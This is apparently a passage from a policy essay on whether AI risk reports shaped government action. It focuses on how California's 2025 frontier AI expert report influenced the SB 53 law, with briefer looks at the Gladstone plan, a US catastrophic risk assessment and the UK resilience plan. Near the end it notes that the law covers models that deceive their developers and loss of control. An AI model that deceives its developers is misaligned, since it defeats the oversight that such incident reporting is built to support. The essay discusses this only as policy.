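| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | A promise to keep exploring the risks from AI | The 2026 resilience report refers to the Analysis |
| California expert report, June 2025 | A state law on frontier AI, September 2025 | The law names the report and repeats its wording |

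Congress does not appear to have adopted two of the main Gladstone proposals, which were to create a new agency and to ban training above a compute ceiling. The State Department does not appear to have said whether it adopted a third, which was to add AI to the dangers it monitors. President Biden's executive order on AI did resemble part of the plan in requiring developers to tell the government about very large training runs. But he signed it in October 2023, four months before Harris and colleagues finished the plan, so the plan can't have caused it. The Harris brothers may still have had some influence on the order, because they had been briefing officials since 2021.

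The US catastrophic risk assessment should have had a better chance of influencing policy, because the Act of 2022 requires the government to follow it with a strategy and an exercise to test that strategy. Two years later, FEMA does not appear to have published the strategy or announced the exercise. Officials may have done some of this work privately, since emergency plans can be sensitive, but there is no public evidence that the assessment changed how the United States prepares for an AI catastrophe.

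In July 2026, the UK government reported on the first year of its Resilience Action Plan. The report's one paragraph on AI covers jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes, and says that officials "continue to explore" the challenges. The report lists no action specifically about AI. By contrast, a similar assessment of ecosystem collapse led the government to commission a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning, which is close to what the advocates of triggers want for AI.

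The British government also works on AI risk outside the resilience plan, through the science department's own AI risk register and its AI Security Institute. The plan itself includes cyber measures that would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, such as an index of how well critical infrastructure can withstand attacks. But people outside government can't tell from the plan whether the Chronic Risks Analysis changed any decision about AI.

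The strongest influence in the same document comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. The government says it improved its crisis response in line with the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, and it has held the country's largest ever pandemic exercise. The inquiry seems to have influenced officials more than the register's high rating for pandemics did before Covid-19.

### California's report and the law that followed

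The best-documented case comes from California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He then asked three experts to lead a report on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

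Their group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released the final version on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. They told policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. They recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harm. They also advised lawmakers to allow changes to the thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers, including what the thresholds measure.

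Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the state Senate passed it on 28 May as a bill about whistleblowers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener amended the bill in July, after the final report came out, to incorporate the report's findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

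The law requires companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

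The law's link to the report is unusually clear. Its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), name the expert group and follow several of its principles almost word for word. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and matches them with its provisions. For example, Bommasani and colleagues had suggested requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so, and the law lets any member of the public report one. The law also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, which fits the idea of marginal risk. Each year the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered.

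But the committee also credits SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as sources. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster and the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the bill both as enacting the experts' recommendations and as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Wiener also had good reason to cite the governor's own experts, whether or not they had changed his mind, because he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt.

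Legislators adopted the parts of the advice that they could pass. Bommasani and colleagues had named three main ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information. The law's findings repeat that sentence but leave out third-party evaluations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the committee, legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies must now explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an auditor to check what they say.

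There is therefore good evidence that the report shaped the law's contents, but weaker evidence that California would have had no such law without it. Wiener might have introduced another bill anyway, though the governor might have vetoed that one too.

Bommasani and colleagues took their account of capabilities and risks mostly from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. The committee also quoted the international report's discussion of the evidence dilemma to legislators. These citations show that the international report reached lawmakers in Sacramento, but it is harder to tell whether it changed any votes.

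The law may eventually produce some of the evidence the experts wanted, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known injuries, might count only under a clause about models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely mainly on an anonymised annual summary, due from January 2027.

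### What politics can do to a report

A change of government can end a policy without anyone refuting the evidence for it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. The Gladstone plan had a similar problem, because the administration that commissioned it left office less than a year after the plan was finished. A law is harder to set aside than a report, but the 2022 Act shows that a legal duty achieves little in public if nobody insists on it.

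Commissioning a report can also postpone a decision. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but that rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A critic could fairly say that the evidence already existed and that commissioning a report let him delay legislation for a year, though he did sign a law at the end of it. That law required much less of companies than SB 1047, and an outsider can't tell how much of the difference came from the experts and how much from lobbying.

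Both sides of an argument can use a report that makes no recommendations. Someone who opposes a bill can quote the half of the evidence dilemma about needless rules, and a supporter can quote the other half. This is a drawback of the neutrality that lets rival governments support the International AI Safety Report. But when a report makes detailed recommendations, people who dislike them may dismiss its evidence too.

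Shared facts can still narrow a dispute. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the danger was real and that California needed safety protocols. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. They agreed on the first of the minister's three questions but not the other two. A year later, much of the bargaining over SB 53 was about audits, penalties and how large a company had to be before the strictest duties applied. The bill had also become much weaker, which probably did as much as the experts to reduce the opposition. Even so, legislators can compromise on an audit date or a revenue threshold, but not on whether a danger exists.
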